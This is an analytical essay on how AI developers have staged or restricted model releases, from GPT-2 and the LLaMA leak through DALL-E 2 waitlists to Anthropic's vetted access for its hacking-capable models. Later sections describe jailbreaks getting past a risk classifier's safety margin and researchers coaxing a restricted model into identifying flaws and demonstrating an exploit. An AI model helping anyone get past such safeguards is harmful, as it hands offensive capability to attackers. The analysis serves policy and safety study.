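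Google's generosity had a commercial motive, according to Gokaslan. For a time its processors were the easiest to use for models of this size, and published replications advertised them. After Leahy attracted attention, Google's team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. OpenAI was trying to coordinate researchers, but a hardware supplier could benefit from helping those who didn't cooperate.

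Gokaslan and colleagues report that OpenGPT-2 and the largest GPT-2 had similar perplexities on most test sets. Shevlane describes OpenGPT-2's scores as generally slightly worse than those of the largest GPT-2 but better than those of the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had released two days earlier. OpenGPT-2 was therefore an open substitute for the largest GPT-2, the one model OpenAI was still withholding.

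The students published their model for two reasons. They argued that delaying a release could protect the public only if the model was hard to reproduce, and they had just shown that it wasn't. They also considered large language models the best available means of detecting synthetic text, so defenders needed one. In April 2023, people were still downloading the students' training dataset, OpenWebText, almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

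In February, OpenAI wrote that some researchers had the technical capacity to replicate GPT-2, and that withholding the model would limit how many could do so at first. In August it reported having spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and said that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size. Both statements were true at the time, because the groups had kept their models private. By then, the restriction depended on every capable group being willing to wait, and OpenAI didn't know who all the groups were. Solaiman and colleagues complain that they largely couldn't learn the status of replication efforts. Yet the Brown students had emailed several times with technical questions for the GPT-2 researchers and received no useful answer. They had not contacted OpenAI's policy team, which was trying to coordinate releases.

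### Countermeasures and norms

A week after OpenGPT-2 appeared, Cohen told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding the model had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication. OpenAI's own work partly contradicts him. OpenAI found that RoBERTa made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of equal capacity, and training such a detector required GPT-2's outputs rather than its weights. OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each model size and setting in May. But outsiders who wanted to study the output of fine-tuned versions, as the Middlebury group did, needed the weights. OpenAI also said it published the largest model in November to make detection easier, which partly supports Cohen's claim.

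Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release of GPT-2 as practice. He said that developers of far more capable AI would need many historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one. On this view, it mattered little whether GPT-2 itself was dangerous or easy to copy. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release wasn't particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent.

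Several companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did, and the Israeli company AI21 also held back, although it thought the risk of fake news was exaggerated. Nvidia trained a model more than five times as large as GPT-2 and published the code but not the weights. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity, which suggests that companies followed the norm partly to protect their reputations. The norm had less influence on other companies. In September 2019, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was easier to steer than GPT-2, without consulting OpenAI's policy team.

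OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November. It acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give others an example of a complete staged release. The same employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it delayed malicious users by four to seven months.

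### LLaMA's approved researchers

Meta restricted who could get its LLaMA language models rather than staging their release by size. On 24 February 2023 it announced four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply for access, and the company would decide case by case. Successful applicants could download the weights under a licence for non-commercial research. Meta argued that limited access to large models was holding back work on their bias, toxicity and false statements.

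LLaMA also appealed to people outside that group. Willison (2023), in *24th February 2023*, quotes Meta's paper as reporting that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers.

On 3 March, a week after applications opened, someone posted a link to LLaMA's weights on 4chan (Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*). The link led to a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so no single server holds the only copy. CyberScoop reports that the model was soon available through several torrents and that someone asked on Meta's own GitHub page for a link to one to be added.

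Meta's application process was a gate on the download, and such a gate depends on everyone who passes it. If each of $n$ recipients independently leaks the file with probability $p$, whether through disloyalty or a stolen password, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If, for illustration, 500 recipients each had a 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be more than 99%. To keep the overall risk below 5%, Meta would have had to reduce each recipient's chance to about 1 in 10,000, which would be hard to do by reviewing application forms. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta in June to ask how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria.

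Staging by size avoids most of this risk. In February 2019, a dishonest user of GPT-2 could leak only the 124-million-parameter model, which was already public. OpenAI shared the larger models with only a few partners, and Solaiman and colleagues recognised that each additional partner would increase the chance of a leak. OpenAI could also have stopped after any stage if it had found serious abuse. Meta offered all four sizes at once, so one leak ended the restriction on the whole family.

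Outsiders then adapted the models quickly. LLaMA was trained only to continue text, so it often failed to do what users asked. On 13 March, a Stanford group released a demonstration of Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated by OpenAI's commercial model text-davinci-003. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, put the cost of reproducing their model at under $600 and found that it behaved much like text-davinci-003 in a preliminary evaluation. By 14 March, LLaMA was running on an old Pixel 5 phone, at about one second per token (Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*).

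The Stanford group took its demonstration offline, partly because of hosting costs, and held back Alpaca's weights while it consulted Meta. But it had already published the training examples and the method, which others used to make their own versions. One version used low-rank adapters, which are also used to copy faces, according to notes by Zach Manson. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary in favour of openness, points out that the LLaMA leak left conscientious researchers bound by Meta's rules while bad actors could ignore them.

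Blumenthal and Hawley argued that Meta should have foreseen the leak. They reported that LLaMA would write a note claiming to be from someone's son who needed money, a request that ChatGPT refused. They could cite little actual harm, and one example was the use of LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They accepted that researchers can do things with weights that they can't do through a hosted service, but asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API or on its own machines.

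If Meta had hosted LLaMA instead of sharing its weights, the approved researchers could not have leaked it, but others could still have trained a similar model. The copy of GPT-2 took skill, months of work and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and was slightly worse than the original. The LLaMA leak took one person with access to the files, and everyone who downloaded them got the exact model Meta had built. A model that costs far more to train is harder to replicate, but that expense does not protect it once someone has copied the weights.

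## Waitlists for GPT-3 and DALL-E 2

On 11 June 2020, almost three years before LLaMA leaked, OpenAI offered GPT-3 to software developers through an API. It kept the weights on its own servers and made people apply for access. In 2022 it did much the same with its image generator DALL-E 2. Both services had a waitlist, from which OpenAI admitted users when it chose.

### What a waitlist controls

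A waitlist lets the developer decide how many people use a model and how fast that number grows. If the developer picks people from the queue instead of admitting them in order, it also decides who gets access. With an API, it can also approve each product customers want to build.

These choices affect how quickly the developer learns about misuse. If a kind of misuse occurs in a share $r$ of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ requests is $1-(1-r)^n$. For misuse that occurs once in 100,000 requests, the developer needs about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A few thousand active users can make that many requests in weeks. A small group can therefore reveal fairly rare abuses, but only if it resembles the public. A group of hand-picked artists and academics may include nobody who would try a particular abuse, however many requests they make.

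Ending a waitlist is also much less drastic than publishing a model's weights, because the developer still controls access and can close accounts, tighten filters or bring the waitlist back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI published no open-weight language models between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025, so GPT-3's weights stayed private long after its waitlist ended.

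### GPT-3

OpenAI (2020) chose an API partly because it needed revenue and few customers could have run such a large model themselves. It also said it could respond to misuse more easily if it could still adjust access. It presented this as a lesson from GPT-2, whose misuse it could not prevent after publishing the weights.

Customers had to pass a review before their products went live. OpenAI asked how risky the product was, who would use it, and what the customer planned to do about misuse. It was particularly wary of products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A customer could improve its chances of approval by restricting the topics, limiting the length of the output, or having a person check the output.

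According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), OpenAI initially planned for the private beta to be free and last two months, but the waitlist lasted seventeen months. OpenAI (2020) reported tens of thousands of applications by September 2020. By March 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps. So for its last eight months, the waitlist no longer kept the number of users small. It delayed new users, but the review of each product probably did more to limit misuse.

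OpenAI (2021) dropped the GPT-3 waitlist on 18 November 2021 and attributed the change to its progress on safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. It kept its product reviews and monitoring, and it prohibited political campaigning, spam and adult content, among other things. Developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still couldn't sign up, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

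### Open models after GPT-3

When the waitlist ended, nobody had published a model as capable as the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The best-known open alternative was GPT-J, from the volunteer research group EleutherAI.

| Model | Weights available | Parameters | Compared with GPT-3 | Who could download it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Close to the GPT-3 version of similar size | Anyone |
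| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | Between the two largest GPT-3 versions | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | Roughly equal in Meta's own tests | Researchers approved by Meta |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | Similar in size, weaker on many English tests | Anyone, under a licence with use restrictions |

Only OPT-175B had restricted access. Meta published smaller versions freely but made researchers apply for the full model, as it did with LLaMA nine months later. BLOOM, built by BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, was open to anyone who could run it. But at two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 350 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. GPT-J needs only about 12 gigabytes, which made it much easier to misuse at home, though it was much weaker than BLOOM.

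OpenAI's service had also improved by then. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that developers overwhelmingly preferred the company's instruction-following models to the original GPT-3. An open model that matched the GPT-3 of 2020 was therefore still behind what OpenAI's customers were using in 2022. That gap mattered less to a spammer, who needs passable text in bulk, than to a business that needs a model to follow instructions.

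### DALL-E 2

OpenAI started much smaller with DALL-E 2. In April 2022 it gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other people it trusted, according to OpenAI (2022). In May it began adding up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist.

Selection at this stage was fairly informal. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* describes how an OpenAI employee invited its writer, who had mused in public about what he might do with the system. This involved little vetting, though a known journalist has a reputation to lose. Having so few users also let OpenAI rely on requests, which it could hardly have done with a million strangers. It asked users not to share realistic pictures of faces, and Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, wrote that the company believed this had been effective.

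On 20 July OpenAI announced that it would invite a million people from the waitlist within weeks. Inviting that many at the May rate would have taken nineteen years. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) also introduced payment. Users got some free credits each month and could buy 115 more for $15. Even then, Michigan Public (2022) reported that it was unclear whether DALL-E would ever be fully available to the public.

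OpenAI removed the waitlist for DALL·E 2 on 28 September 2022, when more than 1.5 million people were using the service to make over 2 million images a day. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gives safety as the reason for the timing, saying that real-world use had helped OpenAI make its filters more robust and build new ways to detect and stop misuse. Five weeks later the service had over 3 million users, who made more than 4 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

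Google was stricter with Imagen, an image generator comparable in quality to DALL-E 2. In May 2022 it published a paper about Imagen but gave the public no access, citing the risk of misuse and the biases in training data taken from the web. Solaiman classes Imagen as fully closed. Withholding access prevented outsiders from misusing Imagen directly, but it also meant Google could not learn from watching them use it.

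Stability AI used ideas and components from Google and OpenAI even though both companies kept their finished image generators closed. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* says that the model drew on insights from Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion also interpreted its prompts with CLIP, a model connecting images with text that OpenAI had published in January 2021. Google researchers helped to develop DreamBooth, which people soon used with Stable Diffusion to copy real faces.

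### Stable Diffusion's short stages

Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion with two research groups and several other partners. It planned from the start to publish the weights, but did so in steps.

1. More than 10,000 testers used the model through a bot on the chat service Discord. They made 1.7 million images a day, almost as many as DALL-E 2's users were making in late September.
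2. On 10 August 2022 Stability AI announced that researchers could apply for the weights. ActuIA puts the number of researchers at about 1,000.
3. In mid-August the company opened a website, DreamStudio, where anyone could try the model. The site restricted sexual and violent prompts, but The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) pointed out that the downloadable version would not.
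4. On 22 August it published the weights for everyone.

The researchers had promised not to pass the weights on. The original terms, preserved in Esser (2022), *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, allowed only research and forbade distribution without consent. Somebody leaked the model anyway. Solaiman writes that this happened 12 days after the first hosted release, but gives no calendar date. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the incident to 17 August, based on a single press report, and records that 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked model. The two accounts agree if Solaiman counts from about 5 August, during the Discord test. Counting from the release to researchers on 10 August gives 22 August, the day the weights became public.

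If the leak happened on 17 August, it brought public access forward by five days. The leaked version was also nearly the same as the public one, which had only a little more training than the version researchers received, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The leak therefore mattered much less than LLaMA's, because Meta had not planned to release its model to everyone.

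Stability AI's remaining controls were a licence and a filter. The licence banned uses including harassment, disinformation and the exploitation of minors. It also reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", though a developer has no practical way to do this on a computer that runs the model offline. The filter, which users could adjust, removed images they might not want. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) concludes that these measures were no substantial barrier to misuse. It adds that the beta reportedly did not include deliberate tests for sexual images of real people. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) reports that pornography made with versions of the model, some of it depicting real people, then spread quickly online.

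### Did Stable Diffusion end the DALL-E 2 waitlist?

OpenAI ended the DALL-E 2 waitlist 37 days after Stable Diffusion became available for anyone to download, but the longer sequence of events makes it less obvious that one caused the other.

| Date in 2022 | Access to DALL-E 2 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| April | 200 people | |
| May | Up to 1,000 more a week | Google announces Imagen |
| June | | A miniature imitation of DALL-E becomes popular |
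| July | Invitations for 1 million people | Midjourney opens its image generator to the public |
| August | | Stable Diffusion goes to researchers, then to everyone |
| September | No waitlist | |

OpenAI loosened access to DALL-E 2 the most in July, a month before Stable Diffusion's release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant but who is responsible anyway*, which reported on the figures OpenAI published in May, had already predicted a larger rollout that summer. By September, OpenAI had admitted so many people from the waitlist that removing it was a fairly small step. OpenAI had also ended the GPT-3 waitlist when no open model matched GPT-3, so it didn't need a rival to push it to widen access.

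Competition could still have affected the pace. The GPT-3 waitlist lasted seventeen months and the DALL-E 2 waitlist less than six. The miniature imitation, described in Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022), had shown in June how many people wanted such a tool. Midjourney opened about a week before OpenAI's July announcement. VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* mentions Midjourney and Stable Diffusion as context for the September decision, but it cites nobody at OpenAI who gave them as a reason. An OpenAI employee had admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to GPT-2's final release. No comparable admission about DALL-E 2 is known, though a company would have little reason to volunteer one. Stable Diffusion may have brought the end of the waitlist forward by some weeks, but it can't explain the July expansion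 unless OpenAI acted in anticipation of its release.

### What the early users taught

OpenAI's main lesson from GPT-3 was that it had prepared for the wrong kinds of misuse. It had expected political disinformation, but it also had to stop people using the model to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies. By March 2022 it had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups misusing GPT-3. It didn't say how many of them had come through the waitlist or how many others it had missed, so the figure can't show how well the waitlist worked.

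OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's output because it feared long misleading articles. When it tried longer outputs with a few customers, it found that the limits had had little effect on violations of its rules. It came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

Both lessons depended on real users and on hosted access, which let OpenAI see what people did and change the limits for some of them, but neither required a waitlist. OpenAI could have run the length experiment with a few selected customers while the service was open to everyone else. The waitlist kept the number of abusers down while OpenAI was still writing its rules. This was useful because OpenAI was, by its own account, slow to deal with misuse that it had no clear policy for.

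By 18 May, users of the DALL-E 2 preview had made over 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those that users downloaded or shared, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. The Decoder calculated that this meant 450 violations in 3 million images. That is an upper limit on confirmed violations, because users don't download or share every image they make, and it excludes violations that the systems failed to flag.

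This low rate is weak evidence of how the public would behave, because OpenAI had chosen many of the users for being trustworthy, but it is more useful for planning. If users had downloaded or shared every image and the system had flagged 0.05% of them, reviewers would have had about 1,500 images to check over the whole preview. At September's volume, they would have had 1,000 a day at the same rate. The best argument for the DALL-E 2 waitlist is that growing gradually gave OpenAI time to hire reviewers and improve its software before the workload grew.

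Early users also flagged biased images. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a change that made the model depict more varied people when a prompt such as "firefighter" did not specify race or gender. In OpenAI's evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Paid testers could have found this problem by entering a list of occupations.

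Outsiders could study Stable Diffusion's early users without the developer's help. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) collected 14 million images and 1.8 million different prompts for *DiffusionDB* from the model's public Discord channels, where people had used it before release. More than 65,000 images came from prompts naming Donald Trump and more than 48,000 from prompts naming Joe Biden, and some of these images portrayed them negatively. Other prompts asked for female celebrities in sexual scenes or scientists adding microchips to a vaccine. The server banned sexual and violent images, but some got past both the filter and the moderators.

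Wang, Montoya and colleagues could not reliably estimate how common sexual images were, because about two-thirds of the images their own detector flagged were harmless and it missed an estimated 70% of the explicit ones. They also suspected that the testers were mostly AI art enthusiasts, so this group was not representative either, even though it was fifty times larger than OpenAI's first one.

Stability AI had the same evidence in its own channels before 22 August, and said it used data from the beta to prepare the release. But it released the public version only 12 days after the researchers' version, and Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

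## Vetted access to models with strong hacking ability

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, waited longer between release stages than Stability AI had. It gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released a filtered model of the same class to the public 63 days later. Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a system or take it over.

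A hacking request has no subject who could consent, so Anthropic and OpenAI check the user instead. Escape, a company that sells security testing, gives the example that either a criminal or a defender might ask a model to find a broken authorization check and prove it is exploitable.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

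Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because its models had suddenly become better at writing exploits. It had tested its earlier model, Opus 4.6, on flaws that Mozilla had since fixed in the Firefox browser, and the model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, by the programmer Willison (2026), quotes these results. Willison remarks that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was warranted in this case. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also mentions observers who suspected a sales pitch, but calls it reasonable to restrict the full model while security teams catch up.

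Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers hadn't known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Willison found the fix in OpenBSD's public records, dated 25 March and surrounded by code about 27 years old. His check confirms only one of the thousands of findings, but it is evidence from outside the company. The fix's date also shows that defenders had begun to benefit before the announcement.

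For many flaws that were still open to attack, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the string, but once Anthropic reveals them, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the company knew of the flaw in April.

### A public model with a wide safety margin

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that general release would require safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. These safeguards were hard to make both strong and precise because so much security work looks like an attack. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone.

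Anthropic was able to release a Mythos-level model for general use mostly by accepting imprecise safeguards. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but different safeguards. Anthropic launched both on the same day, with Mythos 5 limited to trusted Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes how Fable 5 routes risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, which can't complete the dangerous ones. Anthropic expected this to catch some legitimate work too.

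Classifiers decide which requests to hand over, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why they catch so many harmless ones. In a simplified version of the scheme, the classifier gives each request a risk score $r$ and blocks it if $r \geq \tau$. Suppose that requests become truly dangerous at a higher score, $h$. The gap $h-\tau$ is what Anthropic calls the safety margin, and requests inside it are probably harmless but blocked anyway. Now suppose that a jailbreak, a technique for getting past safeguards, makes a request look less risky by an amount $d$. A dangerous request gets through only if

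$$r-d<\tau \quad\text{with}\quad r\geq h, \qquad\text{which requires}\qquad d>h-\tau.$$

A weak jailbreak therefore unlocks only things that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic made this precautionary margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which also blocked some programmers' ordinary requests. Real requests don't fall neatly on one scale, so a jailbreak could still work unusually well for one kind of task.

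### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, Anthropic received a US export-control order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered even foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Account-based access controls can enforce a rule only if the developer has already collected the information the rule depends on. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the vetted partners.

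The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It gave the same task to other models, and all of them could produce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China. Anthropic ran these tests while it was trying to get its product back, but others could repeat them.

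Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the case for the government's concern. Anthropic had decided that the model without safeguards was too dangerous to release, so if users could easily defeat the safeguards, the public version might be nearly as dangerous. This reasoning is sound, but the Amazon report didn't show that anyone could unlock the full model. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak (one that opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour), though it conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually.

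The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it flagged harmless coding requests more often.

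### Access to results only

Anthropic next looked for ways to let more defenders benefit from Mythos 5 without letting them give it instructions. From 21 August, business customers could have it scan their code through Claude Security, which lists the flaws it finds and suggests fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a patch or an alert.

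This resembles a speech service that offers only preset voices, and it also depends on hosted access. The protection is less complete, though, because a report of a flaw shows where the flaw is, while a preset voice reveals nothing about a victim's voice. The protection also depends on customers submitting only code they own, as Anthropic intends. Open-source code is available to everyone, so someone could submit another project's code as their own unless Anthropic checks for this.

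### What Anthropic asks of applicants

Security professionals who need to instruct the model themselves can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The programme used to have one level and covered only less capable models. On 6 October Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 had been limited to vetted partners since its launch in September. The conditions below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

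| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations whose team does offensive testing | Organisations authorised to test such systems |
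| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Decision | Target of two days | Target of two weeks, currently longer | No target, reviewed with the US government |

An individual must have a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence that the applicant does red-team work. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent contract, test report or client reference with confidential parts removed. A criminal could still set up a company and wait a year, but that takes far more effort than signing up for a voice-cloning service with an email address.

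In-house and government teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is the closest thing in the programme to a consent check because, unlike the future victims of an unknown flaw, the owner of a computer system can agree to an attack on it. Applicants attest to this approval themselves, but for an in-house team the applicant and the owner are usually the same organisation, and Anthropic has already verified its identity.

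Approved users still face limits. All tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage, among other things. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. To limit how long a stolen key remains useful, it requires organisations with Defense Access to replace the keys their software uses at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys at all. Unlike someone who downloaded LLaMA, a thief who steals a Mythos key loses access to the model when the key expires or Anthropic notices the theft.

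Vetting also gives Anthropic and OpenAI power over other companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that they now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. In June, while Glasswing was growing to about 200 members, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. The new tiers should narrow that gap, especially for individuals, who can now apply. But a testing firm that can't get access has to compete with firms that have it.

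Anthropic has since launched Mythos 5.2, again only for vetted organisations. It is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Its price starts at $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview, so price now excludes fewer people. *Claude Mythos 5.2* also shows that a model's name is a poor guide to what needs restricting. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, which is outside the Mythos class, scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. The programme therefore controls the safeguards on Opus as well as access to Mythos.

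### OpenAI's programme and a slower launch

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking ability only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' June report on Fable 5. Axios doesn't describe the documents OpenAI asks for or how it checks identity, so the programme's strictness is hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI seems to switch off the safeguards for those it trusts most, while Anthropic unlocks work by tier and keeps some prohibitions for everyone, though Axios may have used "unrestricted" loosely.

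The two programmes overlap in whom they accept, since Escape announced its admission to both on consecutive days. Anthropic's results table lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on CyScenarioBench. Each laboratory's score came from different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is better.

Both companies have also held models back. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company also introduced new safety practices. Anthropic had no plans to release a model known only as "Model 2", which was stronger than Mythos 5. It used both models heavily for its own coding and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model inside the company protects outsiders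 from its misuse, but it also prevents outside defenders from using it.

### The November pause

In August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Models already on sale stayed available, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

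The announcement came in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay was partly meant to guard the weights better, and that no security incident had prompted it.

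A company can pause a model's general release and still give vetted customers access. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general release, but its partners used it for two months while the public had nothing comparable from the company. Anthropic could handle its next model the same way.

### How far behind open-weight models are

All these gates apply only to hosted models, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured how soon open-weight models reach the same hacking ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI matched open-weight models with closed models that had similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

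AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve the 18 easiest tasks, while the 8 hardest needed an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

In the second kind of test, the model had to plan and carry out a complete attack on a simulated computer network by itself. AISI gives detailed results for one network, "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model generally had ten runs.

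| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None, worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI concludes that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range applies to GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network, where it did worse than a closed model that was already seven months old and had not been the best when it was released.

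The longer lag on the network may mean that open models are worse at sustaining a plan than at individual skills. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and a stall doesn't show which ability was missing. The networks also had no active defenders, so a good result there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

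Price and safeguards did little to limit the open models. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repeated runs don't help if there is a step the model can never complete. Refusals hardly affected AISI's tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar finding by the non-profit SaferAI, that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given.

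The lag between closed and open models doesn't always delay attackers. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were already on sale when the open models caught up with them, so a criminal who could get past their safeguards didn't have to wait. But the public couldn't use Mythos Preview at all, so access to its abilities stays restricted for the months until an open substitute appears.

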